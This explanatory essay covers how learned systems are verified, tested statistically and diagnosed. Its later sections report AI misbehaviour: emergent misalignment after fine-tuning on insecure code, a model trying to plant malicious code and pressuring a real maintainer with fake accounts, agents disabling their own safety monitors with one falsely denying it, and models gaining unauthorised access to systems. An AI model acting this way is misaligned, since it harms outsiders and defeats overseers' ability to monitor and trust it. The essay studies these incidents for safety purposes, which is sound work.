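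The networks in the 2026 problems had between about a hundred and 138 million adjustable values. Some problems concerned robustness to changed pixels. Others concerned whether a controller keeps a drone stable, whether predicted power flows respect the limits of the grid, or whether a filter still recognises a medical question after someone rewords it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. It proved that the property holds in 1,982 cases, about 59 per cent of all the questions, and found a counterexample showing that it fails in the other 1,182. Counterexamples are also useful to an engineer, because each is a failure state that testing might never have found.

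Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a lack of expertise in writing such tools is no longer much of an obstacle.

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, and named the image classifier VGGNet-16 as one network that was still hard to verify. VGGNet-16 has 138 million adjustable values and takes pictures of the same size as the pedestrian detector's. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGGNet-16 set, some of which let every colour value vary. But the gap has not closed. VGGNet-16 dates from 2014, each of the 18 properties concerns a single photograph, and the same program succeeded on only 123 of 200 properties for two small transformers, a more modern type of network. The Academies saw no feasible way to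 scale these methods to large language models.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to two colour levels classified 84 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and was provably robust on 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate eight levels, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent, which are too low for a detector in a car.

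The programs that check neural networks can also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On the 200 transformer questions, a program that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200, far more than the winner, and the people who proposed that set warn that it may not expose false proofs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The competition doesn't yet require programs to produce proofs that a small, trusted checker could examine, as Rocq did for Claude's proofs about ordinary code.

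### Nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula

Local robustness is not what people want from a pedestrian detector, a more basic problem that faster tools would not solve. If each colour value may go up or down by one level, a proof for one photograph covers about 3^150,528 pictures, a number with nearly 72,000 digits. That is far more than testing could ever cover, but all the pictures would look the same to a person. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of colour values change by large amounts and the proof no longer applies. In one set of competition problems about a moving camera, the camera typically moves only a hundredth of a millimetre.

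A robustness proof also does not establish that the detector's original answer is correct. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof shows that it will also miss her in every other photograph it covers.

Engineers want the detector to report a pedestrian whenever the picture contains one. Proving that it does requires an exact definition, in terms of colour values, of when a picture contains a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, and the National Academies make the same point about cars in images. Anyone who could write it would already have a perfect detector and would not need to train one.

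One answer is to describe the changes with a second network, called a *generative model*. It can turn a few numbers into a realistic picture, so engineers can vary those numbers instead of the pixels. In one set of competition problems, a generative model slants handwritten digits, and six programs settled all 72 questions about whether a classifier still reads them correctly. In another set, a generative model draws the car ahead from five numbers, including its distance. The programs had to prove that a separate network would estimate that distance correctly from the picture. The winner proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. The National Academies consider this approach promising for changes such as weather, which no limit on pixels can describe. However, the proof covers only the pictures that the generative model can draw. If it never draws a person in a wheelchair,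 a detector that misses wheelchair users can still pass.

Engineers can also reserve proof for the parts of a system that have exact requirements. ACAS Xu is one example, because distance and speed are already numbers. In another set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a controller obeys a safety rule in every state within fixed limits, not just near a few examples. Three programs settled all 12 questions in that set. In a car, engineers could try to prove that the controller brakes for every pedestrian the detector reports. Such a proof would be useful, but it wouldn't cover pedestrians the detector misses.

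Dietterich's reply is that engineers can often recognise bad behaviour without a definition of correct behaviour. He proposes taking two similar training examples, x₁ and x₂, and finding the point between them where the network *f* departs furthest from a straight line:

max over α from 0 to 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)) |

Suppose a learned controller brakes at 80 per cent of full force for a pedestrian 10 metres away and at 40 per cent for one 20 metres away. A straight line between those two points gives 60 per cent at 15 metres. If the network gives 10 per cent, engineers have found a suspicious gap. They can then work out the right response for that case and retrain the network on it, repeating the process until they find no more gaps.

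The method needs meaningful quantities such as distance, because averaging two photographs only produces a double exposure. Dietterich also warns that the known ways of finding the largest gap may not scale. Some correct answers should change abruptly, as when a traffic light turns red, so a gap is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error.

People can recognise a pedestrian even though they can't define one, so they can check a sample of pictures and mark the ones the detector got wrong. This can show how often the detector fails, as long as the sample resembles what the car will meet on the road, but it can't rule out failures on pictures outside the sample.

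## Can a failure rate be measured before deployment?

Engineers can put an upper limit on a system's total failure rate without listing any failure states. Suppose they check a pedestrian detector's answers on 3,000 randomly chosen pictures from the roads where a car will drive, and find no mistakes. The detector probably doesn't fail often, because one that got one picture in 100 wrong would almost certainly have made a mistake on at least one of the 3,000.

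To calculate the limit, let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for a small *p* is very nearly e^(−*np*). Engineers look for the *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For the detector, which had no failures in 3,000 trials, that limit is 1 in 1,000. If the rate were any higher, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*. If one trial fails, the limit at 95 per cent confidence rises to about 4.7/*n*.

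The rule works for hand-written programs and neural networks alike, because it doesn't depend on how the system works or how many inputs are possible. But showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

### 340,000 years for one unit

Civil aviation commonly requires a critical system to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would still need 34 years.

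The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even if it were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure covers only one critical system, and each aircraft has many.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and noted that a changing one would require even more testing. Extrapolating from the fall in failure rates as programmers remove bugs didn't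 help, because in all six programs they examined, finding the last bug that needed removing would alone have taken at least 45,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no other information should expect after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing, but one can be 95 per cent sure only about the next 53 hours.

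Evidence from outside the test is of limited help. If a company has used the same development method on ten projects and all ten met their target, a similar formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will miss its target. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long test improves the estimate, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They thought this problem affects all complex systems, including pure hardware systems, because any complex design can contain subtle mistakes.

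Nobody could measure such low failure rates before release for hand-written software either. Engineers still approved it, mostly on evidence about how people had designed and checked it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) points out that the large amount of safety-critical software in service suggests this approach works. Learned systems have a much shorter record in safety-critical service.

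### Targets that testing can reach

Ashmore also shows why a modest measured rate is useful. In his example, a system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup B both fail. C has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and B has a rate of 1 in 100. Analysts often enter an absurdly low rate for the program, such as 10^−31, which makes C appear to cause nearly all the risk. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the program and B fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming independence. That is ten times the risk from C, so the analysts would have spent their money on C when the program and its backup posed the larger risk.

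Testing can support claims of failure rates much lower than 1 in 100 if the system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the flight target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that systems with infrequent inputs often do more computing per input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

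Ashmore calculates that it takes 4.61 million tests without a failure to claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in a million cases. His team's test equipment ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish in less than eight minutes. The tests ran this fast because another program, based on a formal specification, checked the answers. A pedestrian detector has no such specification, and a person who spent ten seconds on each picture would need almost 13,000 hours to check 4.61 million of them.

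An error rate of one per million pictures would be poor for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, since it would mean an error about every nine hours. But most of these errors would be harmless, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one picture can find her in the next. Engineers therefore need the rate of dangerous failures per hour or per mile, and they have to test the whole car to measure it.

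### Counting crashes

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule to show that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate at least that low. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate an injury rate as low as that of human drivers.

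Waymo reports that its driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly the first of those distances. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
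|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It takes the human drivers' crashes from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. For the "any reported injury" row, it also adjusts upward for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

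These are the company's own figures, but they come from crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can check the list. Waymo says there is no perfect comparison between the two kinds of data. It also leaves a crash out of the first row until it has the police report, so the count of three could rise. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the true reduction anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

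The figures don't establish how often the cars kill someone, because the first row combines deaths with serious injuries, and human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three deaths over that distance. They also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo operates. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

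This is good evidence that a company can measure the failure rate of a system with large learned parts, but most of it was collected after the cars began carrying passengers. Waymo calls the data retrospective and uses a separate safety case to decide when its cars are ready. Kalra and Paddock were right that test drives could not establish that rate before deployment.

### When failures come in clusters

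Test drives produce many minor events. California has required companies to report each *disengagement*, when a test car leaves automated mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from between December 2017 and November 2019 at four companies, and the results depended heavily on the method.

Although Waymo had the most disengagements, 224 against 58 for Zoox, it had driven so much further that its rate was lower, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles against 0.593. Incident counts without mileage would have put the companies in the wrong order.

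Pan and colleagues also tested whether disengagement rates were falling. The simplest model assumes that disengagements are independent events, but the variance in Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what that model predicts, perhaps because some months included harder routes. They therefore widened the error bars by the square root of that factor, about 1.4. Waymo's rate had seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, but with the wider bars the data were compatible with anything from a 5 per cent monthly fall to a 1 per cent rise, so there was no clear trend. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI, about 7 and 14 per cent a month, remained clear.

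Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a safety driver may take over when nothing is wrong or fail to notice a problem.

Clustering weakens the 3/*n* rule in the same way. If the 3,000 pictures in the detector's test were consecutive frames from one camera recording 30 frames per second, they would cover only 100 seconds of driving. They would amount to only a few independent trials, too few to support the limit of 1 in 1,000.

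### The test must match the use

The rule also requires testers to choose inputs with the same probabilities as in real use. If all 3,000 pictures show clear weather, the limit of 1 in 1,000 doesn't apply in fog. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary greatly from one user to another. Distribution shift makes the problem worse for a detector, because roads keep changing after the test.

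The system must also stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain high confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero whenever developers retrain a model. If a company retrains its model every month, and 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, each version accumulates only about 300,000 hours. Even a month without failures supports an upper limit of only one failure in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times higher than the aviation target.

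Image collections seldom match real use, because somebody chose what to photograph or which search results to keep. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that adding images doesn't solve this. Suppose nine in ten real pictures are easy, and a detector gets all of the easy ones right but only half of the hard ones. Its true accuracy is 95 per cent. If collectors are only a fifth as likely to keep a hard picture as an easy one, the measured accuracy will be close to 98.9 per cent. Collecting more pictures the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about four percentage points too high.

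In practice, nobody knows how strongly the collectors favoured easy pictures, and nobody can work it out from the collection alone. Goldman and Tsotsos show that when this is unknown, the best general limit on the error doesn't shrink as the collection grows. They cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

They conclude that testing on images held back from training has little statistical foundation. That is too sweeping, because their limit allows for the worst possible selection, such as a collector who keeps only the pictures a detector gets right. They also accept that some test sets are close to random samples, such as all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year, if next year's are similar. A company that saves random moments from the routes it already serves is in much the same position, though it still has no random sample of the next city.

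### Dividing the inputs into cells

Engineers can correct for a mismatch if they know how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and the share of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong. The overall failure rate is the sum of their products. With three cells, it might look like this:

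| Cell | Share of use | Errors within the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.7% |

If cell C later makes up 30 per cent of use and cell A only 50 per cent, the total rises to 1.7 per cent, and nobody has to repeat the tests. The method can therefore handle a distribution shift as long as the new inputs fall in cells the testers have already measured.

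In the paper's worked example, a network sorts inputs into two classes, and each input is two numbers between 0 and 1. The closest two points from different classes are 0.004013 apart. Dong and colleagues therefore use square cells with sides of 0.004, assuming that all points in a cell that small belong to one class. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells. They estimate each cell's share of use by smoothing the existing data, and its errors by testing random points in the cell.

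The resulting failure rate was 0.49 per cent. An unweighted average over the cells would have given 0.30 per cent, which is too low because errors were concentrated near the border between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

The method has a serious gap in cells that contain no known examples. For these cells, Dong and colleagues decide the correct class by a vote among the model's own predictions. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, all its errors there would count as correct, and the method would miss the unknown hazards that testers most need to find. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the vote is correct, and they hope later research will relax this assumption.

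Photographs create many more empty cells. Dividing each of the pedestrian detector's 150,528 colour values into only two ranges would give 2^150,528 cells. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers. They estimate the share of use from those numbers, then test a random selection of cells around pictures they already have. This makes the calculation possible, but the result no longer covers regions far from the collected pictures. It also depends on those pictures representing real use, and Dong and colleagues admit that they may not, since developers often balance their training data on purpose.

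### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Language models receive so many questions that even a very rare failure will happen to someone. A developer may test a few thousand questions before release, while users ask millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures at that larger scale from a small set of test questions.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester can calculate that a question has, say, a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful answer without asking it a million times. An ordinary pass-or-fail result would not show that probability.

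The forecast uses only the riskiest questions in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the probabilities of failure on these questions tend to follow a regular pattern, which testers can extend to larger numbers of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 10 questions has a probability of 10^−12, the riskiest of 100 has 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. If that continues, the riskiest of 100,000 questions will have a probability of about 10^−0.75, or 18 per cent, although the highest probability in the test was only 0.1 per cent.

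Such forecasts held up for as many as 1,000 times the number of questions in the test, and the behaviours they covered included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. This is an advance on the 3/*n* rule, but it depends on the pattern continuing. It also still needs test questions that resemble real ones, and users trying to break a model's safeguards will not choose their questions at random.

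### From 50 per cent to 99 per cent

The best-known measure for agents is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an agent completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The highest figure METR gave in November 2026 was 27 hours. A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for safety engineers, who would like to know the horizon at 99 per cent.

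The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one into the other in 2025. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, if it has not failed already. Statisticians call this a constant *hazard rate*, which has nothing to do with hazards in the safety engineer's sense. Success then halves with every further 27 hours, like the remainder of a radioactive substance, and the 99 per cent horizon follows:

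0.5^(t/27) = 0.99

t = 27 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes

The 23-minute figure is a prediction of Ord's model, not a METR measurement. The main evidence for the model is that it roughly fitted METR's earlier results. In March 2025, for example, the leading agent had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent success and about 15 minutes at 80 per cent, compared with the 19 minutes that a constant hazard rate predicts. Ord also found that people's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their own mistakes, and agents could learn to do the same.

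There are also reasons to expect the hazard rate to fall during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent will often fail the hardest ones early, so the tasks still in progress are easier. In repeated runs by Sediqin and colleagues, most failures were on tasks the agent never passed. This fits the explanation, although long tasks could produce the same result.

A slight change in the hazard rate has a large effect on the answer. Replacing *t*/27 in the formula with (*t*/27)^*k* gives a hazard rate that falls over time if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The March 2025 figures correspond to a *k* of about 0.8.

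| Required success rate | Falling (*k* = 0.8) | Constant (*k* = 1) | Rising (*k* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.5 hours | 8.7 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 99.9% | 27 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 7 minutes |

Engineers can test a claimed success rate of 99 per cent without relying on any of these curves. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 successes in a row on independent 23-minute tasks would support the claim, and those tasks would take skilled humans only 115 hours. An agent that succeeds exactly 99 per cent of the time would pass such a test only once in 20 attempts, so it would have to be somewhat better than the claim or take a longer test. For a claim of one failure in a million tasks, the same rule requires 3 million successes in a row, and somebody would have to supply the tasks and check the results.

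## Can causes be found when the internals are opaque?

Engineers can use a measured failure rate to accept or reject a system, but to know what to repair, they need to find the cause of the failures. The usual ways of finding a cause depend on the system having parts with known functions.

### Tracing a failure through the parts

An engineer can reason about the chemical reactor from causes to effects and from effects to causes. If the cooling pump stops, water no longer carries heat away, so the temperature rises, the pressure follows, and the relief valve opens. A team can fill in the "effect" column of an FMEA this way before anything goes wrong. After a burst, an investigator works backwards. The pressure passed the limit, so either something added too much heat or nothing removed it, and the valve failed to open. Each step leads to a part she can take out and test. Engineers call this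 *root-cause analysis*.

A trained network also has parts, but nobody gave them functions. Take again the tiny network with two neurons, in which a positive *y* means "pedestrian":

y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x1 − x2)

The network misses the pedestrian at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.3, where *y* is −0.3. An investigator could blame the 2, because replacing it with 1 raises *y* to 0.1, or the 0.5, because replacing it with 0.1 also gives 0.1. Either change alters the output for many other inputs, including some the network already got right. She can't say which number is wrong, because neither has a separate function.

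A large language model has billions of parameters. Each behaviour depends on very many of them, and each parameter contributes to many behaviours.

### 280,000 lines of throttle code

Engineers who can read every part of a system may still not find the cause of a failure. In 2010, after many drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated without warning, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to examine the cars' electronic throttle control. NASA's engineers spent ten months on the examination and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code.

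Their 2011 report found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed cases. That left two mechanical causes the regulator already knew about: floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal, and pedals that stuck. NASA also wrote that the system was too complex to prove that its electronics could not be responsible, and that the lack of proof that they were at fault did not clear them.

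The question came up again in 2013, when an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied the code for well over a year. He testified that one corrupted bit in memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle and ran several of the throttle's safety checks. According to Barr, NASA had wrongly believed the memory corrected such errors automatically. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

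The verdict did not scientifically establish the cause, and Barr could not show that the task had stopped in that particular car. The investigations showed how the throttle might fail, but not whether it had failed that way on the road.

### A cause found inside a language model

The best-known attempt to trace a language model's misbehaviour to something inside it concerns *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with an answer containing security holes the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

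Betley and colleagues narrowed down the cause with two comparison sets. The change did not appear in models trained on secure answers to the same requests, or in models trained on the insecure answers when users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore did not seem to cause the change, and the researchers suspected that the model had learned from the apparent malice of giving it to someone who didn't want it.

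OpenAI researchers then looked inside the model. For this work, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the activity in one layer of a model as a mixture of a few *features* from a large catalogue. Their catalogue had 2.1 million features, and they searched it in four steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad answers.
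2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it began to misbehave, and weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether they stopped.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten strongest features.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, while weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that the model had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give such answers, along with those characters' other habits.

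This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions and the behaviour changed accordingly. The misbehaviour was also easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent, although the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects but had removed less of the original habit.

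The toxic persona explained only some of the misbehaviour. Strengthening it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, which depended on other features such as one for sarcasm. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. Someone investigating a failure in the field may have none of these advantages.

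### How far the diagnosis generalises

Later work supports the diagnosis in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers back to nearly normal. They also searched a million web pages for texts that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

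Such a feature may merely describe a model that has already gone wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by identifying the relevant internal directions before any misaligned training and comparing them with random directions. The results suggest that the training draws on something already present in the model.

Other researchers found the effect itself less dependable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, with larger models more susceptible. It also appeared late, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and its reversal both depended heavily on apparently minor properties of the training data, and that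 changes in the model's internal representations did not track its behaviour. An investigator who finds this kind of misbehaviour in a new model therefore has good reason to suspect the persona features, but still has to test them in that model.

Even where the features do cause the misbehaviour, they may not be its only cause. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers penalised a model during fine-tuning for using the features they had identified. This worked for a single pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned with longer training. It returned even when the researchers froze every layer after the blocked one, so the model did not need to change those later layers to get around the block.

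One of Betley's comparison sets also caused more misalignment than it had first appeared to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained models on that set, in which users request insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's. The legitimate purpose had therefore prevented much of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it had also hidden some of it.

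### Replaying an incident from outside

Investigators can also look for causes by rerunning the model under changed conditions, without examining its internals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

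The obvious explanation was an honest mistake, which more information should have prevented. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work up to just before the attack, of the kind that software regularly produces during long tasks, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

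Several simple explanations did not survive:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" | Replace them with neutral ones | The model still continued the attack |
| Missing information | Add all 16 clarifications | It continued in all 25 runs |
| Inability to recognise the harm | Ask directly | After about four clarifications, it usually said that the attack would do harm and was out of scope |
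| Weak reasoning ability | Compare with less capable Claude models | They gave fewer invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated |
| A peculiarity of one model or situation | Run eight models in 100 new scenarios | Six attempted such an attack at least once, and Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs |

An explicit instruction not to attack made far more difference than the facts did. When the instruction was added to the 16 clarifications, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent), which is still far too often for a safety rule. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

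Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified were for thinking the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer really was a person, so sound reasons were available for the opposite conclusion. The comparison with less capable models is more convincing.

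A second possibility, compatible with the first, is that Anthropic's training taught the model to judge harm correctly when asked but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. When the researchers questioned the model after every step, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though it had seen no good evidence for this. A correct answer at the start of a run therefore doesn't show what the model would have said later in that run.

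The researchers lacked detailed information about the training, so they could not determine what in it had produced either pattern. The replay began when the model was about to attack, so it is better evidence about what would have stopped the attack than about what started it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in only nine of 43 runs in the original tests. Because Järviniemi and colleagues added random selections of clarifications, their main result concerns the amount of information rather than the effect of each fact.

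### Two incidents without an explanation

In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

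According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The right countermeasure depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough if the agents were too eager, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring could find another reason to do so.

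A replay could help show whether the agents were merely overzealous or treat monitors differently from other components. Overzealous agents should be just as ready to remove anything else that seemed to be in the way, while agents that treat monitors differently should remove monitors more often than components with the same effect on the work. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

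The contrast with AISI is partly one of time, since OpenAI made its statement about two weeks after the incidents, while AISI's study took almost three months. OpenAI has also found at least a partial cause before. After some earlier incidents, it noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do better.

### Conventional systems are opaque too

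Defenders of the engineering methods can reply that nobody fully understands a large conventional system either. The Toyota case supports them, because NASA spent ten months with the source code and circuit diagrams and still could not rule out an electronic cause.

Investigators of a language model are better off in one respect, the evidence available to them. Barr had a possible mechanism but no record of it in the crashed car, and nobody can rerun a fatal crash. AISI had a detailed record of what Mythos 5 did and could run the model from the same point hundreds of times.

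The conventional investigator then has an advantage, because she can isolate a cause, change it and show that it has gone. If a floor mat traps the pedal, a mechanic can shorten the pedal and check that it clears the mat. If one software task controls both the throttle and its safety checks, engineers can move the checks elsewhere, deliberately stop the task and see whether the checks still work. The averaging function is simpler still, because a proof shows that the repaired line is correct for every input.

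The same is true of the conventional parts around a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and had access. Engineers can correct such a setting and test the connection, but this doesn't explain why the models acted as they did once they were online.

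Researchers have made progress on the first two steps for causes inside the model. Wang and colleagues isolated a feature and changed it, and the behaviour changed with it. Showing that a cause has gone is much harder. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code examples and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, so the ordinary examples seemed to have prevented the problem. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3 per cent were misaligned.

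They knew to try that format because they had chosen the training data themselves. A developer who doesn't know which examples caused a failure would have to guess which wording might bring it back. It is also unclear why Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, attempted an attack in only 0.3 per cent of runs in the 100 scenarios. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had removed the cause or the models had become better at recognising the test.

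## Does fixing known failures one at a time make a learned system safe?

If a developer does find and remove the cause of a failure, the system's failure rate falls only by the amount that cause contributed. The failure rate after a series of such repairs depends on how many causes remain and how often each one produces a failure.

### Two programs with the same failure rate

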